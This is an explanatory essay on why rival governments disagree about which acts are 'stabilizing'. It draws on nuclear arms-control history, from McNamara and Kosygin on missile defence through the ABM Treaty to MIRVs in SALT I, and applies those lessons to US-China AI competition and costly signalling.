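# When rivals disagree about what counts as stabilizing in AI competition

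## What "stabilizing" means and why rivals read it differently

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. Apart from the dialogue's name, the two announcements match almost word for word.

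The two names for one set of meetings are a mild case of a common problem: rival governments can both want stability, and sign a statement saying so, while disagreeing about which acts produce it. One government builds a missile defense and calls it protection, while its rival sees preparation for an attack. A ban on selling advanced computer chips, or a company's published policy on AI safety, can cause the same kind of disagreement. In a line that appears in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Benjamin Wilson writes that the history of arms-control debates after 1960 could be told largely as arguments over which policies stabilize and which destabilize.

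### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear arms control that usually covers two conditions. Crisis stability means that neither side is under pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability means that neither is under pressure to build more weapons in response to the other's buildup.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of crisis stability in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the starting point for Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013). The instability comes from weapons that can destroy other weapons. Suppose state A's missiles could wipe out most of state B's missiles on the ground. In a bad enough crisis, B has a reason to fire before it loses them. A can work this out, so A has a reason to fire before B does, and B can work that out too. War can therefore start even if neither government wants one, as long as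 each fears that the other is about to attack.

A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, breaks the loop. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles help provide it because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. If both sides have it, waiting is safe and firing first gains nothing. This requires each country to remain vulnerable to destruction by the other, which is why arms controllers can call a purely defensive weapon destabilizing.

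Acton argues that arms races come from the same fear of a first strike, over a longer period. A state with this fear can raise the alert level of its forces within hours, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Over months it can move weapons it already has. Acton thinks the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had learned in early 1962 that the Americans had studied a first-strike plan. Over years a state can build more weapons.

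Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that this idea of stability treats war as the product of a misunderstanding, when countries mostly attack for other reasons. Acton grants that politics causes wars. He claims only that if relations have already collapsed, for whatever reason, it is much better that nobody feels pushed to fire first. That seems a sufficient answer, though it means a relationship can be "stable" in the technical sense and still be very hostile.

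Even specialists use the terms differently. In a 2017 talk to American physicists, Pollack treated "first-strike stability" as another name for crisis stability. Acton uses it to cover only the hardware (how hard the silos are and how accurate the missiles are), leaving out panic, bad advice and garbled messages, any of which could also start a war.

Governments are much looser. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the talks on the New START nuclear treaty, counted three uses of "strategic stability", which Acton sets out:

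- no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force;
- no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- a region or a world in which states live in peace and harmony.

Acton finds that the US government usually, but not always, keeps to the narrow use. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, it mostly tied stability to reducing the incentive to strike first, but also claimed that a ban on nuclear tests would strengthen strategic stability by making nuclear weapons less prominent in national strategies.

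Russian use of "strategic stability" has broadened further. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) traces the first use of the term that both superpowers accepted to a US-Soviet statement of June 1990, which stayed close to the narrow meaning. Russia's 2010 military doctrine listed attempts to destabilize individual states and attempts to undermine strategic stability as a single danger. McDowell thinks this probably refers to the "Color Revolutions", the uprisings that weakened Russian influence in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. If so, the doctrine treats protests within a country as a matter of strategic stability. But it also tells the armed forces to maintain strategic stability and nuclear deterrence, which sounds like the narrow meaning.

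Much of the Chinese literature that Acton cites holds that strategic stability implies balance and symmetry, so the classic concept does not fit a relationship in which one country is far stronger. Chinese officials used the phrase anyway, and in September 2026 they and their American counterparts named respect, fairness and reciprocity as the basis for "strategic stability" between the two countries. Those terms are much closer to Warner's broadest meaning than to anything about missiles.

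### The security dilemma

A shared definition of "stabilizing" would not end the disagreement. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Steps that one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, whatever the intention. The second state responds, the first takes the response as proof of hostility, and both end up worse off than if neither had acted. Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when a state cannot tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

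AI does badly on the second count. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. Rivals may also fail to distinguish a company's project from a government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

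### Words, facts and interests

When two governments disagree about whether an act is stabilizing, they may be having any of three different arguments.

Rivals may disagree about words when they use one term with two meanings. Acton complains that people debating missile defence talk past each other for this reason. The term "AI" causes the same problem. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after the two countries announced a channel for AI talks in November 2023, points out that in many of their exchanges the term covers everything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons. A disagreement is about words if it disappears once each side replaces the disputed term with a full description of what they mean by it.

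Rivals may disagree about facts, meaning the same thing by stability but differing over whether a particular system threatens it. Missile defence is the standard example. As McDowell explains, the dispute is hard to resolve because many experts doubt that the interceptors work well, but Russian leaders worry about what the systems might become by the 2040s, which a failed test today cannot settle. The equivalent question in AI is whether a country with a large lead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way everywhere indefinitely. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that this is possible, but that a rival might attack merely because it believed it was.

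Even the effects of safety work are open to factual dispute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase overall risk because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. Real developers may behave differently, but someone who believed this result could sincerely regard a rival's safety programme as a reason to worry.

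Rivals may also disagree about interests or good faith. Both understand what is meant, but one side dislikes it or doubts that the other will keep its word. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Shared definitions would not have resolved that objection. Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that a proposal that locks in one country's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals.

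The three kinds mix in practice, and a dispute that seems to be about words can also be about interests. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that Russia would accept no further nuclear cuts until the parties had addressed every factor affecting strategic stability. This partly reflects a broad definition of stability, but an open-ended list of factors is also useful to a government that would rather not sign the next treaty. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each explains Russia's position.

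Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to limit further spread. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint. If AI follows the nuclear precedent, the powers' interests would have to align before a shared definition helped much.

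### Trust in numbers

Doubts about good faith are the hardest to settle by talking, since an insincere rival can give the same assurances as a sincere one. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what a promise can and cannot do.

Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI programme or to race. The table gives the payoff to country A.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
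|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

A does best under mutual restraint, so A is not greedy. If A thinks the rival will restrain with probability $p$, restraint is worth $3p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Restraint is better only if $p$ is above one half.

If A starts with 40% trust, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so A races even though it would prefer that nobody did. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and both get 1, which is a simple example of the security dilemma.

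Now the rival makes a public commitment to restraint. Suppose that a sincere rival (one that really will restrain) makes such a commitment 80% of the time, and an insincere one (which will race) 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives A's new level of trust:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.32}{0.56} \approx 0.57$$

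At 57%, restraint is worth about 1.71 and racing about 1.57. A restrains.

But suppose A believes that insincere rivals make the commitment just as often as sincere ones, 80% of the time. The same calculation then leaves A's trust at 40%, so A learns nothing from the commitment and races. A restrains itself only if it puts the insincere rivals' rate below about 53%. Two sensible analysts who put that rate at 50% and 60% would therefore recommend opposite policies in response to the same promise. With the original figures of 80% and 40%, A's trust falls to about 18% if the rival makes no commitment.

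### Costly signals

Everything in the example depends on the gap between 80% and 40%. Such a gap usually comes from a costly signal, an act that a state or company with bad intentions would lose a lot by imitating, and which is therefore evidence about intentions. The opposite is cheap talk, such as a private assurance from a diplomat, which a liar can give without losing anything.

Patell and Guest apply this idea to AI. They ask how the United States, if it were about to acquire far more powerful AI than anyone else, could convince rivals that it would not use it to threaten their survival. They sort signals by when the cost falls, using a scheme that they take from the political scientist Kai Quek:

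- Tying hands: the sender pays only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilizing troops is partly a cost of this kind.
- Installment costs: the sender goes on paying in future, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays now and can recover the money by behaving well, as with a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement.

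They think sunk and installment costs would work poorly here. An aggressive country on its way to overwhelming power has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm in the meantime, so it would bear those costs just as willingly. In the example, the bluffers' rate rises to 80% and trust does not change.

Tying hands has a different weakness, because it works only if the penalty outweighs the prize. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage left over a country that had already won. Patell and Guest do note a 2025 survey experiment in which the prospect of public punishment could make assurances credible. They find deposits more promising because a deposit gives the sender a material reason to keep its word, but it would have to be enormous, and there is little precedent for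 it.

Time weakens all four. Governments and the people in them change, so a signal that accurately reveals one administration's intentions is weak evidence about the next. The alternative is to make the feared act impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities. Rivals would then have to verify that no secret system existed elsewhere, so the dispute would again be about facts rather than good faith.

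All of this is theory, much of it drawn from work on troop movements and military bases. It also concerns an extreme case, in which a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest expect real rivals to be less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Each doubt reduces the reassurance a signal has to provide. In the example, Country A's confidence in its rival rose only from 40% to 57%, which was enough.

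## Missile defence from Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, a ring of radars and interceptors meant to destroy warheads in flight. The United States had spent about ten years developing its own system, by then called Nike-X, and Congress had just voted money to prepare for production. President Lyndon Johnson hoped to avoid building it by getting the Soviets to stop building theirs. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, did not see why anyone would start by giving up the weapons that protect people. In 1972 the two countries nevertheless signed the ABM Treaty, which left most people in both countries undefended against missiles.

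### McNamara's case against a shield

The American position came largely from Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, who laid it out in late 1966 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

McNamara argued that the Soviet Union would not attack as long as the United States had a second-strike capability large enough to destroy it as a functioning society. He called this "Assured Destruction" and believed that the Soviet Union wanted the same capability for the same defensive reason. A missile defence that saved most American cities would take that capability away from the Soviet Union. Soviet planners would have to consider that the United States might strike first, use its defences to stop the few missiles that survived, and come out mostly intact. They would therefore add missiles until they could again destroy the United States as a functioning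 society in retaliation.

McNamara estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976. He considered a shield for 25 cities at about $10 billion and a heavier one for 50 cities at about $19 billion.

| American deaths (millions) | Soviets strike first | US strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 25 cities, Soviets add missiles | 90 | 75 |
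| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 50 cities, Soviets add missiles | 75 | 70 |

Soviet planners would care most about the right-hand column, since they wanted their missiles to deter an American attack. After an American first strike, they could expect to kill 80 million Americans if the United States had no shield, but 5 million if it had the heavier one. McNamara thought it a "virtual certainty" that they would expand their forces to compensate, and he assumed they would add 200 mobile missiles against the lighter shield or 650 against the heavier one.

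His numbers do not support everything he concluded from them. Even after the Soviet response, the heavier shield cuts American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 75 million, so it is odd to say that it would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". (He did warn that small changes in the forces would move the figures a lot.)

Offence was not always cheaper than defence, either. If Soviet leaders thought 22 million American deaths would deter an attack, offsetting the shield would cost them a quarter of what the shield cost the United States. At 44 million the costs would be equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would pay about two-thirds more than the Americans. So the argument mostly depends on Soviet leaders being willing to restore their deterrent at almost any price.

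General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attacked this assumption when the chiefs met Johnson in Austin. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), he said that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara called it "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react. When Johnson asked why the two sides disagreed, McNamara attributed it more to the emotional nature of the issue than to calculation. That seems unfair to the chiefs, who disagreed with him about the factual question of what the Soviets would do.

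Later in the same meeting the Air Force chief, John McConnell, said that $2.5 million spent on offence could make the Soviets spend $80 million on defence. McNamara said this was the point he had been making about ABM.

Johnson heard the chiefs again on 4 January 1967, this time alongside several current and former government science advisers. According to the White House record, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), Wheeler said that Nike-X would "stabilize the nuclear balance" and show that the United States was not planning to strike first. George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, said that building an ABM system amounted to preparing for nuclear war. The disagreement that Johnson was about to have with Moscow already existed in Washington.

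McNamara told Johnson in Austin that missile defence would leave each side "no better off", but some of the scientists went further and argued that it would make both sides less safe. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, expected ABM systems to increase the number of deaths in a war, because each side would overbuild in response to the other's defences. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, said that the arms race would accelerate and put more American lives at risk each year.

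### Kosygin's answer

Kosygin gave his fullest response in London in February 1967, when the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains notes that the British let an American official take from their record. We therefore have Kosygin's words only through two sets of note-takers, but his position is clear enough.

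Kosygin understood Johnson and McNamara to be saying that nobody should build defences because offensive weapons were cheaper. He said any child knew they were cheaper, but he was astounded by a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that if every country could perfect its missile defences, nuclear war would lose its power and mankind could live in peace. If countries cancelled their defences, he thought, the money would go into offensive missiles. He would have preferred a programme for renouncing all nuclear weapons.

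Kosygin knew McNamara's argument but rejected its conclusion. He told the British that he fully understood the view that one side's defences stimulate the other to develop new offensive weapons. He also accepted that ABM systems were very costly, and said that his government had not taken a final decision. Part of the disagreement was factual. Kosygin spoke of what would happen if defences could be perfected, whereas Wiesner, who had spent much of his career on defensive systems, had concluded that the offence would always win.

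Kosygin was partly right to suspect that the United States wanted to limit defence and leave offence alone. McNamara's memorandum recommended negotiations to limit ABM systems but made no such recommendation for offensive missiles. It also described the new offensive weapons, including a missile with three separately aimed warheads, that the United States was already buying as a hedge against a Soviet ABM system.

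His own test of peaceful intentions was less fair. He told the British that a country which built ABM systems but did not develop its offensive weapons was concerned with defence, but the Soviet Union was doing both. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 800 to 1,100 intercontinental missiles by mid-1971. Only a year earlier, it had predicted 500 to 800 by mid-1970.

### The exchanges at Glassboro

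Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, about halfway between Washington and New York. Kosygin was in New York for the United Nations debate on that month's Arab-Israeli war. Three months earlier he had told Johnson that he was prepared to discuss ABM systems, but no talks had followed, and Johnson wanted a date for them.

*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* is Benjamin Read's account of the Glassboro summit. On the first morning, Kosygin said that the root of world tension was the development "beyond reason" of offensive weapons, not ABM systems. At lunch, McNamara proposed limits on both. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race, offensive and defensive, which is roughly what McNamara had just offered.

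Kosygin then returned to a recent speech by McNamara, which he understood as opposing defensive weapons because of their cost while favouring more offensive ones. He called this a commercial approach to a moral problem. That afternoon Johnson told him that he had misunderstood McNamara and that the Americans had both kinds of weapon in mind. Kosygin said he was still shocked by the speech.

Two days later they had much the same exchange. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin said that the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems, and Johnson again said that they covered offensive systems as well. Read's later digest has Kosygin objecting to talks on "weapons systems only", which omits the disputed word, "defensive".

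After Johnson's correction, both men said they wanted talks on offence and defence together, but Kosygin still would not name a date, which suggests that the dispute was not about wording. He said he was prepared to come back from Moscow with a team of experts, but saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. Because the United States was spending over $20 billion on Vietnam, he argued, a discussion of cutting military budgets could only be "academic". Later that day he said the two leaders should discuss both conflicts before arms.

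This was a disagreement about interests that went beyond missiles. Johnson wanted a public success on arms control, and Kosygin had little reason to give him one while American aircraft were bombing a Soviet ally. China was already accusing Kosygin of coming to the United States to sell someone out. The State Department's *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective, 1955-1967* (1983) concluded that the two leaders had mostly "talked past one another". That is a fair description, but a clearer conversation would probably not have produced a date for arms talks either.

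American officials went on blaming a misunderstanding. On 4 August 1967, an American in Moscow, probably Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, described a conversation with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in a letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk published by the National Security Archive. He had asked Dobrynin why Kosygin still thought that the United States wanted to limit only defences. Dobrynin agreed that there was probably some misunderstanding and thought that McNamara would have been more convincing in private. But he also said that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer, and the American took him to mean the Soviet military. If that reading is right, the Soviets did not share a single view that the Americans could correct.

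The United States then made its position less clear. In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara explained why a heavy American shield would push the Soviets to build more missiles, as the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* describes. In the same speech he announced a "thin" shield, which would cost about $5 billion and protect against a Chinese attack in the mid-1970s, according to the press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, the political scientist Morton Halperin calls the speech the "most puzzling event" in the American decision.

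In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), McNamara also said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" about an adversary. A Soviet planner who followed this advice would have treated the thin shield as the first stage of a thick one. McNamara himself had told Johnson in January that a system would be almost impossible to stop once begun.

The two governments haggled for another year. In July 1968 Johnson announced that they had agreed to hold talks, but Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, before the two sides could announce a date. The talks began only after Johnson had left office.

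### The two sides swap positions

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By then, as Patrick Garrity and Erin Mahan describe in *Nixon and Arms Control*, each government had taken up something close to the other's old position. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on limiting offensive and defensive weapons together, because the Soviet missile force was growing quickly while the number of American missiles had stopped rising. The Soviet government, whose premier had earlier refused to discuss defences alone, now wanted an agreement on defences alone and formally proposed one in December 1970.

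Nixon also treated his own ABM programme, Safeguard, as a bargaining chip. It was planned to have up to 12 sites, which made it far more ambitious than the Moscow system. In January 1971 Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement in exchange for a freeze on new intercontinental missile launchers while talks on offensive weapons continued. In February Dobrynin reported that the Soviet leadership accepted the link in principle, though it still preferred a deal on ABM alone.

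Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, along with a five-year freeze on some offensive forces. The State Department (1972) explained that neither country could build a nationwide defence, or even a "base" for one, such as a network of large radars that might later support interceptors. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system. The United States kept a site under construction in North Dakota and gave up one in Montana.

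Two hundred interceptors could not have stopped a serious retaliation. McNamara had expected the United States to have about 6,900 missile warheads by 1976 and the Soviet Union to have between 1,100 and 1,600.

The ABM Treaty's preamble contains a version of McNamara's argument that limits on ABM systems help curb the offensive arms race and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Five years earlier, Kosygin had called this kind of thinking misanthropic.

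### Why the Soviet Union changed course

One explanation is that Soviet leaders learned the American theory. A 2020 history in The Foreign Service Journal describes them as baffled at Glassboro, where the Americans supposedly presented the theory to them for the first time, and convinced by 1972. It attributes their confusion to the military's control of Soviet nuclear doctrine, which meant party leaders had probably never heard the relationship between offence and defence explained in detail. This account does not fit the London notes, in which Kosygin summarizes the American reasoning four months before Glassboro and says he understands it.

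Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, made a more careful case for Soviet learning in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978). Drawing on Soviet military writing, he argued that the leadership had come to accept mutual deterrence as a fact and wanted arms limits on that basis. Dobrynin's hint of a long internal debate is compatible with this. On Garthoff's account, the government as a whole changed what it was prepared to accept, so Kosygin need not have misunderstood anything.

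Another explanation is that the Soviets expected to lose a race in missile defence, which would have given them a good reason to want defences capped, whatever they thought about stability. McNamara had thought their system poor. Its radars turned mechanically, a design the Americans had abandoned because it could not follow many targets at once, and he doubted that one group of radars could handle more than eight launchers. The American Safeguard system was going to use radars that steer their beams electronically.

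Brendan Green and Austin Long, in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), argue that Soviet leaders in the later Cold War worried that American technology could undermine their ability to retaliate. Most of the evidence is from after 1972, so it bears only indirectly on the treaty. But if Green and Long are right, Soviet leaders did not regard mutual vulnerability as settled and safe.

The least flattering explanation is that the Soviets wanted to cap American defences while they went on building offensive missiles. Garrity and Mahan's account supports this most directly, since an ABM-only agreement would have left the Soviet missile programme free to continue. The Soviets eventually accepted a freeze on some offensive weapons, which counts against the crudest version of this explanation. But the freeze lasted only five years, while the ABM Treaty had no end date.

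These explanations overlap more than the debate about them suggests. A government that wants to protect its ability to retaliate should want to limit the other side's missile defences, especially if the other side builds better ones. It might also want more missiles as insurance. McNamara described the Soviet Union in almost exactly this way in 1966, and Soviet leaders did not have to adopt his theory to behave as he predicted.

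Judging by the London notes, the strong version of the learning story, in which Americans taught baffled Soviets to think about deterrence, looks wrong. Of the other accounts, the negotiating record best supports the one in which the Soviets wanted to cap American defences, but it cannot show whether fear of American technology or a wish for advantage mattered more. Soviet internal papers from 1969 to 1971 would be better evidence than anything diplomats told the Americans.

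The Americans may not have believed the preamble either. James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that Nixon disliked McNamara's doctrine and accepted the limits largely because Congress was turning against spending on missile defence. Garrity and Mahan describe Nixon lobbying senators in 1971 to keep Safeguard alive so that he would have something to trade. The two governments could each want to limit the other's missile defences without agreeing on why such defences were bad.

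### The dispute over the treaty's wording

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into a defence against ballistic missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Some of the most ambitious ideas involved lasers and other new weapons in space, but Article V of the ABM Treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems.

In October 1985 the administration adopted what became known as the "broad" interpretation, whose main legal author was Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer argued from this wording that the treaty's bans covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972.

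He also relied on an agreed statement attached to the treaty, which said that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss limits on them. He argued that the negotiators would not have needed this statement if Article V already covered such systems. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy it.

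The State Department's 1972 letter is evidence against the broad reading. It describes Article II as defining an ABM system "in terms of its function", which would include a laser that shoots down missiles. It lists development and testing of space-based systems among the prohibited activities and makes no exception for new technology. Supporters of the broad reading could reply that the letter mentions only a ban on deployment when it discusses future systems.

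On the traditional reading, Article V left both sides free to develop and test systems at fixed sites on land, including new kinds of system. The agreed statement was meant to stop them from deploying the results. It therefore had a purpose even if Article V banned every kind of space weapon, so Sofaer's argument from redundancy fails.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad interpretation, as did the Soviet government. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the ratification record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty under the traditional interpretation, so a president could not change that interpretation on his own. Congress then refused to fund tests that the traditional interpretation prohibited. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad interpretation was correct but kept its testing within the traditional one, and the Clinton administration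 formally returned to the traditional interpretation in 1993.

This was the only stage at which the two governments argued mainly about the meaning of a phrase, but agreeing on the meaning would not have settled much. Without the term "ABM system", they would still have disagreed about whether the United States should test weapons in space that could destroy missiles. The wording mattered because it determined whether the United States needed Soviet permission for the tests.

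President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty rather than reinterpret it. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. His administration said it needed defences against small arsenals, such as the one it feared North Korea might build, and that these defences would not threaten Russia's much larger force. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security.

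That left the factual dispute McDowell describes about what a limited shield might become by the 2040s. McNamara had raised a similar worry when he warned Johnson that a thin shield would not stay thin.

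## Multiple warheads and "heavy" missiles in SALT I

While American and Soviet negotiators worked out limits on missile defences, the United States was finishing a weapon designed to penetrate them. The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile hit several separate targets. Some officials in Washington valued it as a guarantee that the United States could always retaliate, while others thought it would give both countries a reason to strike first.

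The two governments did not settle this in SALT I. The Interim Agreement, the five-year freeze on offensive missiles that accompanied the ABM Treaty, limited launchers but not warheads. It barred both sides from replacing light missiles with "heavy" ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. Within three years, American critics were accusing the Soviet Union of cheating.

### How one weapon could look both safe and dangerous

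*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the MIRV programme to President Johnson's approval in January 1965. An interceptor normally stops one warhead, so a missile that releases several can cheaply use up a defence's interceptors.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, wrote in a 1985 essay that MIRVs would leave the United States with more warheads after a Soviet first strike, without the cost of building more missiles (quoted by Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, 2016). On this view, MIRVs were stabilizing because they strengthened second-strike capability.

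The opposite case comes from arithmetic, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and that a single warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. An attacker who aims two warheads at a silo fails only if both fail, so the chance of success is

$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$$

If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can cover only 500 silos. Firing its entire force destroys 455 missiles, leaving the attacker with none and its victim with 545, so neither side has a reason to strike first.

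If every missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can deliver the 2,000 warheads needed to cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles. The attack destroys 910 missiles, leaving the attacker with 333 and the victim with 90. In a crisis, each side would know that whoever fired first would have far more missiles left.

How dangerous MIRVs were depended on how accurate they would become, as well as on how many warheads each missile carried. In the example, a missile with $m$ warheads destroys $0.455m$ enemy missiles on average, so the attacker gains once $m$ reaches three. If the warheads were less accurate and each had only a 30% chance of destroying a silo, two aimed at the same silo would destroy it 51% of the time. A three-warhead missile would then destroy about 0.77 enemy missiles on average, and the attacker would again lose by striking first.

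It also mattered who had them. Suppose country A strikes first and has a shield of 100 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. The table shows what country B could do in reply.

| Who has three-warhead missiles | B's surviving missiles | B's surviving warheads | Warheads that get past A's shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 545 | 545 | 445 |
| Only B | 545 | 1,635 | 1,535 |
| Only A | 90 | 90 | 0 |
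| Both | 90 | 270 | 170 |

Laird's argument works very well if only B has MIRVs, and around 1970 an American planner could see the United States as B. A Soviet planner would have seen the Soviet Union as the country without MIRVs, which in the example cannot retaliate at all. If both countries have MIRVs, B's retaliation is weaker than if neither had them, so Laird's claim about surviving warheads is then false for missiles in silos.

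According to the Defense Department's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, the White House's security staff argued in 1972 that the balance would stay stable even if the Soviets could destroy every Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, because the submarine missiles would survive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a Soviet strike on Minuteman would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The Air Force, which operated the missiles, considered the danger grossly exaggerated.

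The Pentagon's civilian leaders were more worried. Minuteman was the American weapon best able to destroy Soviet missiles quickly. If a surprise attack destroyed the Minuteman force, the president could still attack Soviet cities, but the threat to do so might not be believable, because the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return.

James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, complained that Poseidon, a submarine missile with MIRVs, was "not a very good weapon" because it could not destroy Soviet silos. For crisis stability, this was its best feature, because Poseidon could overwhelm a missile shield in retaliation without giving the Soviets reason to fear for their silos. By contrast, accurate land-based missiles with MIRVs threatened silos and were themselves worth attacking.

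### The proposals of 1970

A ban on MIRVs had to come early because each side could watch the other's missile tests by satellite and radar, but neither could tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles seven times, and it planned 21 more tests over the following year.

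In 1969 Gerard Smith, who was about to lead the American delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no MIRVs, no ABM systems and no more launchers. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium on testing "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". Nixon did not let Smith make the offer to the Soviets. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, the American delegation had no authority even to ask what the Soviets thought about MIRVs, and the Soviets did not raise the subject.

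The State Department continued to press for a MIRV ban, and in March 1970 one of its officials, Ronald Spiers, made the case to his superiors in a memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970). He wrote that the United States would pull ahead in the early 1970s, but that the large Soviet SS-9 missile could carry seven times as much as Minuteman. Without limits, he estimated, the Soviets could have 3,300 warheads capable of destroying hardened targets by the end of the decade. He also wanted low ABM limits, since the United States would need MIRVs if the Soviets built a thick missile defense.

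Spiers also saw why Moscow might refuse a test ban. The United States had tested enough to stop and still deploy MIRVs with confidence, at least against Soviet defences. The Soviets had not, so a ban would lock in their disadvantage. He called this a problem of negotiability, not verification.

Later that month, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) ordered the agencies to prepare four negotiating options, only one of which banned MIRVs. (Kieninger writes that Kissinger then chose "option B", but also describes that option as permitting MIRVs, so the letter is probably wrong.) In April the American delegation in Vienna proposed a MIRV ban, and the Soviets replied with a different one.

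| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

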